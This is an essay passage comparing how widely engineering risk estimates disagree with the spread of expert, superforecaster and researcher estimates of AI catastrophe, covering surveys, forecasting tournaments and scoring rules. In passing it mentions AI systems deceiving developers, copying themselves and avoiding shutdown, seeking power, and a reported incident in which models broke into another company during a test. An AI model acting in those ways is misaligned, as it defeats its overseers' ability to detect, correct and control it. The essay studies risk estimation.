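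Estimates of the harm differed too. One team estimated that if a ship's tank ruptured in weather that disperses gas slowly, the cloud could still kill about 1% of people at a distance of 65 metres. Two other teams put that distance at 10 kilometres. The teams disagreed about how much of the spilled ammonia would evaporate rather than dissolve in the water. For the large refrigerated tank, they disagreed about what "catastrophic rupture" meant. Some assumed that the tank vanishes and releases everything at once. Others assumed that the inner steel tank breaks while the concrete wall around it holds, and one team assumed a hole covering 40% of the roof.

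Suppose a town planner wanted to keep houses out of the area where a permanent resident would have at least a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of being killed by an accident at the plant. One team's calculation gives an area with an average radius of 125 metres, and another's gives 1,310 metres. A planner who hired only one of these teams would have received a report that looked complete, and would not have seen how much the teams disagreed.

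### An embankment that engineers loaded until it failed

In *Reliability of Embankment Performance Predictions* (1976), Hynes and Vanmarcke checked whether engineers' ranges contained the true value by measuring it. They asked seven internationally known geotechnical engineers, who specialise in soil and foundations, how high an embankment could be built before the clay beneath it gave way. Each engineer also gave a range meant to have a 50% chance of containing the true height.

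*Undrained Deformation Behavior of Partially Consolidated Boston Blue Clay* almost certainly describes this embankment. It was 40 feet high and had stood on 120 feet of clay since 1968. In the summer of 1974 MIT and the Massachusetts public works department planned to pile more material on one section until it failed, to test the methods engineers use to predict stability.

None of the seven ranges contained the height at which the clay failed. If the engineers had been well calibrated, each range would have had a 50% chance of containing it, so three or four should have done so. If their errors were also independent, the chance of all seven missing would have been (1/2)⁷, or 1 in 128.

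Their errors were probably not independent, though. The engineers were judging the same clay and had learned much the same theory, so one odd feature of the site could have misled all of them. If all seven shared a single error, a well-calibrated group would miss together half the time. The result is still good evidence of overconfidence, but weaker than it would be if the chance of seven misses were really 1 in 128. The number of misses also doesn't show whether the true height lay somewhere among the seven ranges or above or below all of them. If it lay among them, a reader who looked at the whole spread would have been warned. Otherwise, the whole group was biased in one direction.

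More data did not solve the problem. In 1989 the Malaysian Highway Authority built a trial embankment on soft marine clay in the Muar River valley, after a detailed investigation of the soil. Thirty consultants were invited to predict, among other things, the height at which it would fail. Researchers in the field later used this trial to show how poor their profession still was at predicting slope failures.

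### How often experts' ranges contain the answer

One embankment is only one test case, however many engineers predict how it will behave. Roger Cooke, a mathematician who worked for many years at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands, and his colleagues have assembled a much larger record. Unlike famous disasters, its cases were not selected because they ended badly.

Cooke's method starts by testing the experts. Before they estimate the quantity that matters, such as how often a gas pipeline will fail, they answer questions from their own field to which the analyst knows the answer, or soon will. For each one, the expert gives a low value, a middle value and a high value. The expert should think there is a 5% chance that the truth lies below the low value and a 5% chance that it lies above the high one, so the range between them is a 90% range. The analyst then counts. (Cooke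 uses the scores to give better-calibrated experts more weight.)

If a well-calibrated expert gives 90% ranges for ten questions, about nine of the ranges should contain the correct answer. Eight would be unremarkable. Such an expert would score six or fewer only about once in 80 tests, so a score that low is strong evidence that the ranges are too narrow.

*A study of expert overconfidence* (Lin and Bier, 2008) analysed roughly 5,000 of these 90% ranges from the collection. It found overconfidence overall, but the extent varied widely between studies, between experts and between questions in the same study. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) looked at 320 experts from 33 more recent studies. Roughly seven in ten failed a statistical test of calibration that only one well-calibrated expert in twenty would fail. The test also penalises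 experts whose middle values are consistently too high or too low, so narrow ranges do not account for every failure.

Overconfidence in this record is common but far from universal, since about three in ten experts passed. This variation makes it hard to derive a standard correction. A factor that fixed the average expert's ranges would make some experts' ranges far too wide and leave others too narrow.

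### Why a wide spread of AI estimates is not a sign of humility

The narrow ranges in engineering are the uncertainty that analysts state for their own estimates, whereas the scatter in AI estimates is disagreement between estimators. Engineering teams can disagree too. In the ammonia project the spread between teams was very large, and it was discovered only because someone paid for the same analysis seven times, which is unusual.

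The size of the spread does not clearly set AI apart either. LeCun's figure of below 0.01% and Yampolskiy's 99% differ by a factor of about 10,000, which is less than the factor of 25,000 between the first estimates for the truck's unloading arm. This comparison understates the disagreement about AI, because a probability cannot exceed 100%. Comparing odds (the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't) removes that limit and gives a factor of about a million. However, LeCun and Yampolskiy are the extremes of a very large group and were talking about different outcomes, while the ammonia figures come from six professional teams answering one question.

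The spread also doesn't show whether the individuals are overconfident. Estimates could be just as far apart with narrow ranges as with ranges wide enough to overlap, and people who estimate AI risk rarely give a range.

People can disagree about the chance of a single event without any of them being overconfident, if they have different information. A wide spread in estimates of AI catastrophe therefore doesn't prove that the individuals are overconfident, though a wide spread can prove it for the failure rate of a pipe. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, one forecaster might have no instruments and say 30% every day, while another has radar and says 90% on a third of the days and 0% on the rest. Both are perfectly calibrated, but they are 60 points apart on the days that look wet. This defence is weaker for AI than for the weather, because most of the arguments about AI are public,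 and people who have read the same arguments and still disagree cannot easily attribute it to private knowledge.

### The objection that AI estimators have no common system to analyse

A good objection to comparing the two fields is that the ammonia teams had drawings of an existing plant, whereas nobody has drawings of the AI system that might cause a catastrophe. One estimator may picture a company racing to build superintelligence in 2030 under no regulation, and another may picture slow progress under strict rules. If they give 60% and 2%, they may disagree only about which future to expect. On this view, AI estimates vary mostly because estimators are assessing different scenarios, so the variation is weak evidence about anyone's judgement.

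The ammonia project partly supports this. Much of the first-round spread arose because the teams were, in effect, analysing different plants. When the coordinators fixed the length of the pipe and its hours of use, the gap for the ten-inch pipe fell from a factor of 20,000 to a factor of 6. If a researcher gave AI estimators one detailed scenario with one definition of disaster and one deadline, their estimates would probably move closer together too.

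How much a shared scenario would narrow the range of estimates of AI catastrophe depends on what the estimators disagree about. Agreed assumptions worked well for pipes because the teams already used similar failure rates. They helped little with the truck's unloading arm, where three of the four causes had no data behind them and one team had to guess. Estimates of AI catastrophe depend heavily on steps that also lack data, such as whether developers would notice in time that a system was deceiving them. No database records how often developers fail to notice this in systems more capable than people. So I expect a shared scenario to remove some of the spread but leave a large part of it.

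Agreement reached this way can also be misleading. The coordinators set the length of every pipe at 10 metres, although the final section of the feed pipeline was 966 metres long. This was sensible for an experiment about methods, but it brought the analysts closer to agreement about a pipe that the plant did not have. AI estimators who all accepted the same scenario could likewise agree closely about a future that never happens.

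The objection is a reason not to infer the likely size of AI estimators' errors from the engineers' results, but it doesn't suggest that those estimators are less overconfident. The ammonia teams had drawings, a site visit and decades of failure records, yet for some accidents one team's estimate was thousands of times another's. Someone estimating AI risk without such evidence has more reason to give a wide range.

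## How widely estimates of AI catastrophe differ, and why

Asking many people the same question measures disagreement better than comparing LeCun's figure with Yampolskiy's. Researchers have done this several times for AI, and the answers still differ widely. But some of the studies asked the same people about more than one disaster or more than one date, so readers can estimate how much estimators differ because they answered different questions and how much because they disagree about AI.

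### Experts and superforecasters in 2022

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, where Tetlock is a researcher, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people forecast disasters from AI, nuclear weapons and disease up to the year 2100. The institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes two groups of participants, superforecasters and experts in fields that bear on these risks. They wrote down the reasons for their forecasts and tried to persuade one another. Because a correct forecast of human extinction could never be rewarded, the institute paid for persuasive arguments, accurate short-run forecasts and accurate predictions of what other participants would say.

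According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, the tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall in the human population to below 5,000. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. For a catastrophe caused by AI, the median expert gave 12% and the median superforecaster 2.1%.

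The two groups could agree when they had data. Their median estimates for natural pandemics, which have left centuries of records, differed by a factor of about two. The gap in percentage points was largest for AI.

Few participants changed their minds after months of argument. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, complained that the organisers had asked people to debate too many questions, 59 in all, to persuade each other on any of them. He also wrote that many superforecasters mistook recent progress in AI for the kind of hype that had led to disappointment before.

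But doubts about AI progress explain only part of the gap. Both groups thought that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI as capable as a person in every area) would probably arrive by 2100. When the institute later asked superforecasters to assume that AGI would exist by 2070, their median probability of extinction rose from 0.38% to 1%, still a third of the experts' median, which did not rest on that assumption. The superforecasters mainly doubted that AGI would kill everyone.

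The institute went back to some of the participants in May 2023, and most of them kept their forecasts, even though ChatGPT had come out a month after the tournament ended and the much stronger GPT-4 had followed.

### Surveys of AI researchers

The tournament had few experts, but the research group AI Impacts has surveyed thousands of AI researchers, in surveys in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to its *FAQ*. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the 2023 survey, which had 2,778 respondents who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. The survey's main question on catastrophe set no deadline and asked how likely it was that progress in AI would wipe out humanity or leave it in a state of "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Among the 1,321 people who answered that version of the question, the median was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, according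 to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

AI Impacts carried out the next survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a report on the Hungarian financial news site Portfolio, says the analysis covered 1,580 respondents. On the same question, the median had doubled to 10%, while the mean had risen only to 18.3%.

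The doubling of the median probably exaggerates the change in opinion. People asked for a small probability tend to give round numbers such as 1%, 5% and 10%, so the median tends to jump from one round number to the next. When AI Impacts combined the answers to three versions of the question, 51% of respondents had given at least 10%. If two in every hundred had answered a little lower, the median would have fallen below 10%. The mean, which moves more smoothly, rose by about an eighth. It was well above the median in both years because a minority gave very high numbers. About a quarter of the 2024 respondents put the chance at 25% or more.

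Language models' answers to the AI Impacts question vary much less than researchers' answers do. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports that the answers of 241 models from 33 developers clustered near 10%. Developers train these models on much the same text, so the models' answers carry far less information than 241 independent ones would.

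### Dates and conditions

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. In 2026 the panel gave probabilities for a catastrophe directly caused by AI that would kill more than 10% of the world's population, as the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* explains. Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek version of a Bloomberg article, gives the medians. Because the tournament had asked almost the same question four years earlier, the answers can go side by side:

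| Who answered | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts, 2022 tournament | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 tournament | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI experts, 2026 panel | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Superforecasters, 2026 panel | 0.1% | 0.88% | 2.4% |

In these data, the estimates vary more with the deadline than with the group asked. Each row shows one group's answers to three deadlines, so differences along a row can't come from differences between people. The 2026 experts' estimate was 17 times as high for 2100 as for 2030, and the 2022 superforecasters' estimate was more than 200 times as high. Experts and superforecasters asked about the same deadline in the same year usually differed by a factor of seven or less.

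The experts' estimate for 2100 fell from 12% to 5% between the two studies, although AI had advanced a great deal. The institute assembled the two groups of experts separately, so the drop may only reflect who took part. The panel answered in late spring, before OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a test. The table therefore would not show any effect of that incident on opinion.

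Estimates can vary with the conditions attached to them, as well as with the period they cover. When the institute told panel members to assume rapid progress in AI, both groups' estimates roughly doubled. Public estimates often come with a condition that other people leave out when they repeat them. According to a note in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), Marcus Williams of OpenAI put the risk of extinction within three years at 70%, but only if governments do not regulate AI and developers do not agree to slow down.

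### Definitions of the disaster

Forecasters in the tournament read the two definitions one after the other and gave very different estimates for each. For 2100, the AI experts' estimate of a catastrophe was four times their estimate of extinction, and the superforecasters' was almost six times. The gap between the groups was about the same under both definitions. A tally that mixed the definitions would make people who agree appear to differ severalfold.

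Estimates are much higher when catastrophe is defined more loosely. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 AI experts in late 2025 by the Delphi method, in which participants see one another's anonymous answers and reasons over several rounds and may revise their own. The experts rated 24 kinds of risk over the next five years. For 18 of them, the average expert gave more than a 10% chance of catastrophe if organisations and governments carried on as they were. For AI with dangerous capabilities, such as skill at deception or weapons design, the figure was 21.5%.

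The 2026 panel's experts gave a 0.3% chance of an AI catastrophe over nearly the same period, about a seventieth of the estimate from Saeri and colleagues. But the panel's threshold was 10% of the world's population, or over 800 million people, while Saeri and colleagues counted more than a million deaths as catastrophic. Their definition also included financial losses above $100 billion, even with no deaths, and a collapse of democratic norms. The gap is also wider because they reported means, which a few high answers can pull up, while the panel reported medians. Saeri and colleagues warn that some experts may have pictured one type of harm and ignored the rest, so two experts who both answered 20% could have been thinking of different events, such as a ruinous cyberattack and a war.

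### Wording

Small differences in a question's wording can change the estimates people give. In 2023 AI Impacts gave some researchers a narrower version of its extinction question, which specified human inability to control future advanced AI systems as the cause, rather than AI advances in general. The median answer was 10%, compared with 5% for the broader question, even though the narrower outcome cannot be more likely. Naming a specific cause probably makes the disaster easier to imagine.

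Questions about timing show a larger effect. AI Impacts asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and also when every occupation could be fully automated. In the December 2024 survey, the median dates for these similar-sounding events were 2042 and 2098, 56 years apart. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that the gap was even wider in 2023. Anyone who derives the risk by 2100 from a researcher's expected date for powerful AI will get very different results depending on which question the researcher answered.

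The most extreme case comes from a survey of the public that accompanied the 2022 tournament. People gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower when asked for odds ("1 in …") instead of percentages. Someone who thinks extinction is possible but very unlikely may answer 1% when asked for a percentage and "1 in a million" when asked for odds, without noticing that the first is 10,000 times the second. Readers of the institute's announcement disagreed about the cause. One possible explanation is that people mostly see odds used for rare events such as lottery wins, which pulls their answers down. Another is that the examples of rare events shown with the question lowered them.

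An employee of the institute, replying in a personal capacity, was surprised by the size of the effect but expected it to be weaker among the tournament's participants, because superforecasters work with probabilities all the time and most of the experts already had considered views. This is plausible, but it is a guess, since the institute had not tested those participants this way. AI Impacts asks for a percentage from researchers who are mostly not practised forecasters, so some of their answers of 1% or 5% may mean little more than "unlikely".

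Sometimes the wording changes after people have answered. According to discussion under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute revised its first report on the panel because the report had not made clear that one question asked members to predict other people's later judgements.

Researchers also answer differently when the question is open. Portfolio mentions a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. The two results don't conflict, because someone can put the risk at 10% and still worry more about false information. But readers who saw only one of them would get very different impressions of the profession depending on which it was.

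The effect of a question's wording often cannot be separated from the effect of who was asked. Before a 2026 event on existential risk at Harvard, the audience answered an adapted version of the AI Impacts question. Their mean answer was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among the researchers surveyed in 2023. The audience had chosen to attend an event on this subject, the question contained an extra phrase about "unimpeded" development, people chose from preset ranges, and two years had passed. Any of these differences could have raised the mean.

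### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tested whether haste or misunderstanding could explain the gap that remained after the tournament. It ran what it called an adversarial collaboration, a project in which people who disagree investigate the reasons together. It recruited 11 experts who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. Over eight weeks the participants read background material, argued online and by video, and revised their forecasts. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

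Both groups estimated the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as either human extinction or a collapse in which world output stays under $1 trillion a year, or the population under one million, for at least a million years. The concerned group's median estimate fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three did so because policymakers and the public had begun to pay more attention to AI risk, not because of the sceptics' arguments.

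Misunderstanding does not explain this result well, because each group could summarise the other's arguments. The definition of existential catastrophe explains some of it. If AI seized control and killed billions of people but left a hundred million alive, that would not count. The organisers therefore also asked about the death of more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The sceptics' median was 1% and the concerned group's was 32%. The sceptics' figure was about eight times what they had given for existential catastrophe, so the ratio between the groups fell from about 170 to 32. The gap in percentage points, however, grew from 20 to 31.

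The groups' estimates were closest when the institute asked about a wider range of outcomes over a longer period, the next thousand years. The outcomes were extinction caused by AI, a halving of the population, and a fall in average human well-being to below 4 out of 10. The concerned group put the probability of at least one of these at 40%, and the sceptics put it at 30%.

The shorter deadline explains only part of the gap between the sceptics' 30% and their 0.12%. If a 30% risk were spread evenly over a thousand years, the risk before 2100 would be about 2.7%. The remaining factor of about 20 must come from the longer list of disasters or from the sceptics' view that the danger lies mostly in later centuries, and both seem to matter. The median sceptic expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2450, compared with 2045 for the median concerned participant.

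The two groups mostly agreed on how soon AI would become powerful. The sceptics gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields, and the concerned group gave 88%. They differed over what would follow. The sceptics expected AI to take far longer to exceed people in everything that matters, including physical tasks. They doubted that AI systems would commonly develop goals that lead to extinction, thought it would remain hard to kill everyone, and were more confident that society would respond in time.

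The near-agreement about the next thousand years is weaker evidence than it looks. Two people can reach similar totals by adding up different outcomes, and people have little to go on when asked about the year 3000, which may lead them to give middling figures. Still, the near-agreement shows that many people who appear untroubled in lists of estimates expect serious harm from AI eventually. One sceptic told the organisers that a 1% risk was "a high risk".

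### Questions that might change people's minds

The institute also asked both groups to look for cruxes, meaning questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their estimates for 2100. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Such a finding would worry the sceptics, who put little trust in theoretical arguments but said demonstrations would move them. If testers found nothing by 2030, the concerned group would worry less.

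The institute calculated that the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair, one from each group, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, or by about 5%.

There is a mathematical reason why the gap is expected to narrow so little. Suppose that a concerned person at 25% and a sceptic at 1% both see a 50% chance that testers will find such abilities. The concerned person would move to 30% if they did and 20% if they did not, and the sceptic would move to 1.5% or 0.5%. Each person's two possible future estimates must average out to the present one, because anyone who expected to become more worried on average should already be more worried. The gap between them, now 24 points, would become either 28.5 or 19.5 points, which also average 24, so on average the evidence would bring them no closer.

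The average gap can shrink if the two disagree about what the testers will find. Suppose the concerned person thinks there is an 80% chance that testers will find dangerous abilities, and would move to 28% if they did and 13% if they did not. The sceptic thinks the chance is 20%, and would move to 3% or 0.5%. The gap would then be 25 points if testers found the abilities and 12.5 points if they did not. If the two results were equally likely, the average gap would be under 19 points, well below the original 24. A good crux therefore requires two people who expect different things in the next few years and would both take the result seriously.

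The concerned and sceptical participants disagreed mostly about what would happen after 2030, and the questions that mattered most to one group were seldom those that mattered to the other. Concerned participants cared about progress in alignment research, while sceptics cared about new lethal technologies and about AI systems that had been caught seeking power in harmful ways. Experts and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament had also agreed closely about the near term, giving much the same forecasts for AI performance on three standard tests by 2030. Even if forecasters' records on settled questions turn out to differ, it would be hard to know how well those records predict the accuracy of their forecasts for 2100.

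The institute points out that a question that would settle most of a large disagreement is almost certain to be hard to find, because people who knew of one would already disagree less. It also suggests that better questions may exist. One informative crux for both groups was whether people they respected would change their minds, which suggests that some participants relied on those people's judgement as well as on arguments.

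The two groups started from different reference classes, and this difference lay behind their specific disputes. Sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, so they required very strong evidence for the claim that humanity would rapidly go extinct. The concerned group started from the arrival of humans, which drove many large mammals to extinction, and expected humanity to be in a similar position to those mammals once AI became much more capable than people. No test of an AI model by 2030 is likely to show which group is right.

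### Estimates without ranges

Most estimates of AI catastrophe are single numbers, so the first candidate lesson, to widen each estimator's range, mostly doesn't apply directly. The AI Impacts survey asked each researcher for one probability of extinction. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) explains that, for the arrival of powerful AI, each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability, and analysts fitted a curve to them. The survey therefore measures how unsure each researcher is about dates but not about extinction.

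Some published intervals measure how precisely a group's median or average answer was estimated, although they look like ranges the forecasters stated themselves. The tournament reported 95% confidence intervals for each group's median estimate of total extinction risk, and their upper ends were only two to five times their lower ends. If 10,000 people each wrote "1%, but I could be wrong by a factor of a hundred", the interval around their median would be almost a single point. The interval that Saeri and colleagues give for dangerous capabilities, 16.9% to 26.4%, similarly describes the average of the experts' answers. Their experts did spread their probabilities over five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic, which shows how unsure each was about how bad the harm would be but gives no range around the 21.5% estimate.

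The Forecasting Research Institute's panel measures individual experts' uncertainty on subjects other than catastrophe, largely the progress and effects of AI. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that experts' uncertainty about their own forecasts and disagreement between experts each accounted for about half of the variation across the panel's questions. If the same held for catastrophe, the spread between published point estimates would reflect only about half of the uncertainty, but results from other questions can't establish that it does.

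A few people give only a lower limit. Hubinger wrote "more than" 10%, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said at least 10%, a number he considers absurdly high, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. A correction factor can't be applied to these estimates, because "at least 10%" already allows for any probability up to 100%.

The adversarial collaboration comes closest to supplying real ranges, because it examined how far people's estimates would move after new evidence. The institute illustrated a typical good crux with a concerned person at 25% who sees a 20% chance of a reassuring result. That person would fall to 6.2% after the result and rise to 29.7% without it. A sceptic at 1%, who sees a 20% chance of an alarming result, would rise to 3.37% after it and fall to 0.41% without it. These movements follow one piece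 of evidence, so a full range would be wider. But the concerned person's lowest figure is still almost twice the sceptic's highest. A correction that doubled the distance from each person's estimate to both ends of their range would take the concerned person below zero.

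## What resolved forecasts about AI show about the forecasters

Nobody can yet check a forecast of human extinction by 2100, but the people who made such forecasts also made shorter-term ones, some of which have resolved. If the people who best predicted the last few years of AI had also agreed about the rest of the century, their view would deserve extra weight. Before the 2022 tournament began, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) that judging long-run forecasts would be difficult, because feedback on accuracy is slow and there are only "elusive proxies for long-run outcomes".

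### The tournament's first results

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's questions on AI, clean energy, carbon capture, bioweapons and nuclear weapons had known answers. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to the actual outcomes.

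| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

For the three test scores, these figures are presumably the chance of a score at least that high, since any exact score is very unlikely. If so, most of the results fell inside the groups' ranges but near the top. Only the olympiad result would have fallen outside the superforecasters' 90% range, and none would have fallen outside the experts' range. Individual forecasters may have given narrower ranges than their group's figures imply. The main problem was therefore the direction of the errors, since AI did better than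 expected all four times.

If the four results had been independent, the chance of all of them would have been about 1 in 500 by the experts' figures and about 1 in 30,000 by the superforecasters'. They were not independent, because the same improvement in language models was behind all four. Anyone who underestimated it in 2022 was going to miss every question, just as one unusual feature of the clay could have misled all seven engineers at the embankment.

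Both groups underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, but the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology. Adjusting the climate forecasts to correct for the error on AI would have made them worse.

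Across all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by 0.18 standard deviations, too little to distinguish from luck. Both groups did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, whose average score would have ranked at about the 3rd percentile of participants. But individual forecasters did not beat two simple methods, predicting no change and extending the current trend. Those methods did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen, or quantities that change slowly.

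The institute then sorted participants into four groups by accuracy and compared their estimates of the long-run risks. Accurate forecasters were not noticeably more or less worried about AI than inaccurate ones. The correlations between accuracy and the risk estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

This is weaker evidence than it first appears, because a score based on 38 questions depends heavily on luck, which can hide a real relationship between skill and opinion. Participants also differed little in accuracy, which makes any link between accuracy and views on extinction harder to detect. But for now, nobody can use the tournament's scores to decide whether to trust the superforecasters' 0.38% estimate for extinction by 2100 or the experts' 3%.

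### Forecasts since then

The Forecasting Research Institute's standing panel has continued to underestimate AI on some tests. In late 2025 the institute asked the panel to predict the best score any AI system would reach on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert predicted 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. By the time the institute published those forecasts, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had already scored 33%. But a reader pointed out that the set contained only 15 problems, so each one was worth almost seven percentage points. GPT-5.2 had solved five, while the four best earlier models had solved one each, covering three different problems in total.

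METR estimates the longest software task, measured by the time a skilled person would need, that an AI system can complete with an 80% success rate. In April 2026 the record was an hour and a half. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year and the median superforecaster 3.5. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, nearly matching the year-end forecasts with more than seven months left. The superforecasters no longer expected slower progress than the experts did. They expected AI to manage eight-hour tasks by 2028, while the experts expected it by 2030.

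People who already expected rapid progress did better on benchmarks (standard tests of AI ability), though they still made large mistakes. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey of 421 people, mostly recruited through an AI newsletter and social media. Three-quarters of them put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, above 10% if machines came to outperform people at every task. Their median forecasts for the end of 2025 were:

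| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks; a human expert scores 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
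| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's biggest problem | 2% | 0.6% |

These forecasters were too cautious about cybersecurity and revenue and too bold about software faults and public concern. Those who expected human-level AI by 2030 scored about the same as those who expected it later, so here too the short-run results could not show which group was right about when it will arrive.

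The best-known forecast that proved too fast is AI 2027, a 2025 scenario from a research group called the AI Futures Project. In the scenario, AI takes over programming and then develops into superintelligence during 2027. The group's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted speed. For example, the scenario predicted a top score of 85% on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5%. Revenue slightly exceeded the prediction.

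By August 2026 the group's estimate had risen to between 70% and 90%, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The group had also dropped some older predictions from the calculation, including its benchmark predictions for mid-2025, so the rise does not necessarily mean that AI sped up. The scenario's largest error was about public attention to AI, and its prediction that China would merge its AI projects by mid-2026 had apparently also failed. The group grades its own predictions, but it publishes them individually so that others can check them.

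Members of the group nonetheless ranked high in the 2025 survey. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, one came 10th of 413 and another 16th, counting only those who agreed to share their names. They had overestimated AI progress on the questions where they did worst. So both people with alarming views and people who find those views far-fetched can be good short-run forecasters.

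### Why a good record says little about rare events

Even with more resolved questions, it would be hard to tell who is right about extinction. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor explain why in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, with an argument based on how forecasters earn their scores.

The Brier score is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who says 70% gets (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0 − 0.7)² = 0.49 if it doesn't. The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, and the best possible score is zero. The same forecaster gets ln 0.7 = −0.36 if the event happens and ln 0.3 = −1.20 if it doesn't. Under both rules, forecasters do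 best on average by stating what they believe.

Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters, F and G, who forecast many events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Both know every true probability and state it, except that G never gives a probability below 1%. If the true chance of an event is 1 in a million, G says 1%, which is 10,000 times too high. Narayanan and Kapoor then ask how many forecasts it would take for F to have a 95% chance of scoring better than G.

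F and G differ only on the 1% of events whose true probability is below 1%, and G's errors there barely affect its score. Averaged over all events, F's advantage is about 0.000025 per forecast on the log score and 0.0000003 on the Brier score. Luck has a far larger effect on a single score, typically about 0.5 on the log score and 0.2 on the Brier score. Its effect on the average shrinks with the square root of the number of forecasts, so a hundred times as many forecasts reduce it by a factor of ten. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that telling F from G would take about a hundred million forecasts with the log score and a trillion with the Brier score. These are order-of-magnitude estimates, and a fuller calculation gives about two billion and two trillion.

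These totals assume that F and G answer different questions, but forecasters in a tournament answer the same ones. Most of the luck then cancels, because F and G would give identical forecasts on 99% of the questions and receive identical scores for them, however the events turned out. With the other assumptions unchanged, F would need only about 100,000 questions under either score. That is at least a thousand times fewer than Narayanan and Kapoor suggest, but still thousands of times more than the 38 tournament questions that have come due.

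Because the probabilities in those 100,000 questions are evenly spread, few of the questions concern rare events, and most are useless for telling F from G. Someone who wanted to test G could ask only about rare events. If G gives each of 300 unrelated events a 1% chance and is right, about three of them should happen, and the chance that none will is only about 5%. If the true chance of each is 1 in a million, almost certainly none will happen. So Narayanan and Kapoor go too far when they call a tendency to overestimate such risks "simply empirically undetectable".

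Such a test is much harder to apply to AI catastrophe. There are not 300 separate AI catastrophes to ask about, so the questions would have to concern other things, such as earthquakes, coups and plane crashes. Someone could exaggerate the risk of plane crashes but judge AI risk well, or the reverse. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly argue that an excellent record of forecasting elections would be no reason to believe a forecaster who announced, without evidence, that aliens would land within a year.

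They also make the test look more powerful than it is by assuming that F and G both know the exact probabilities of ordinary events. Real forecasters make mistakes about those too. If G were slightly better than F at elections and inflation, G would score better overall even while overstating every rare risk by a factor of thousands. The corrections therefore don't change Narayanan and Kapoor's practical conclusion that a good record on everyday questions is not evidence that someone can tell a 1% risk of AI catastrophe from a risk of 1 in a million.

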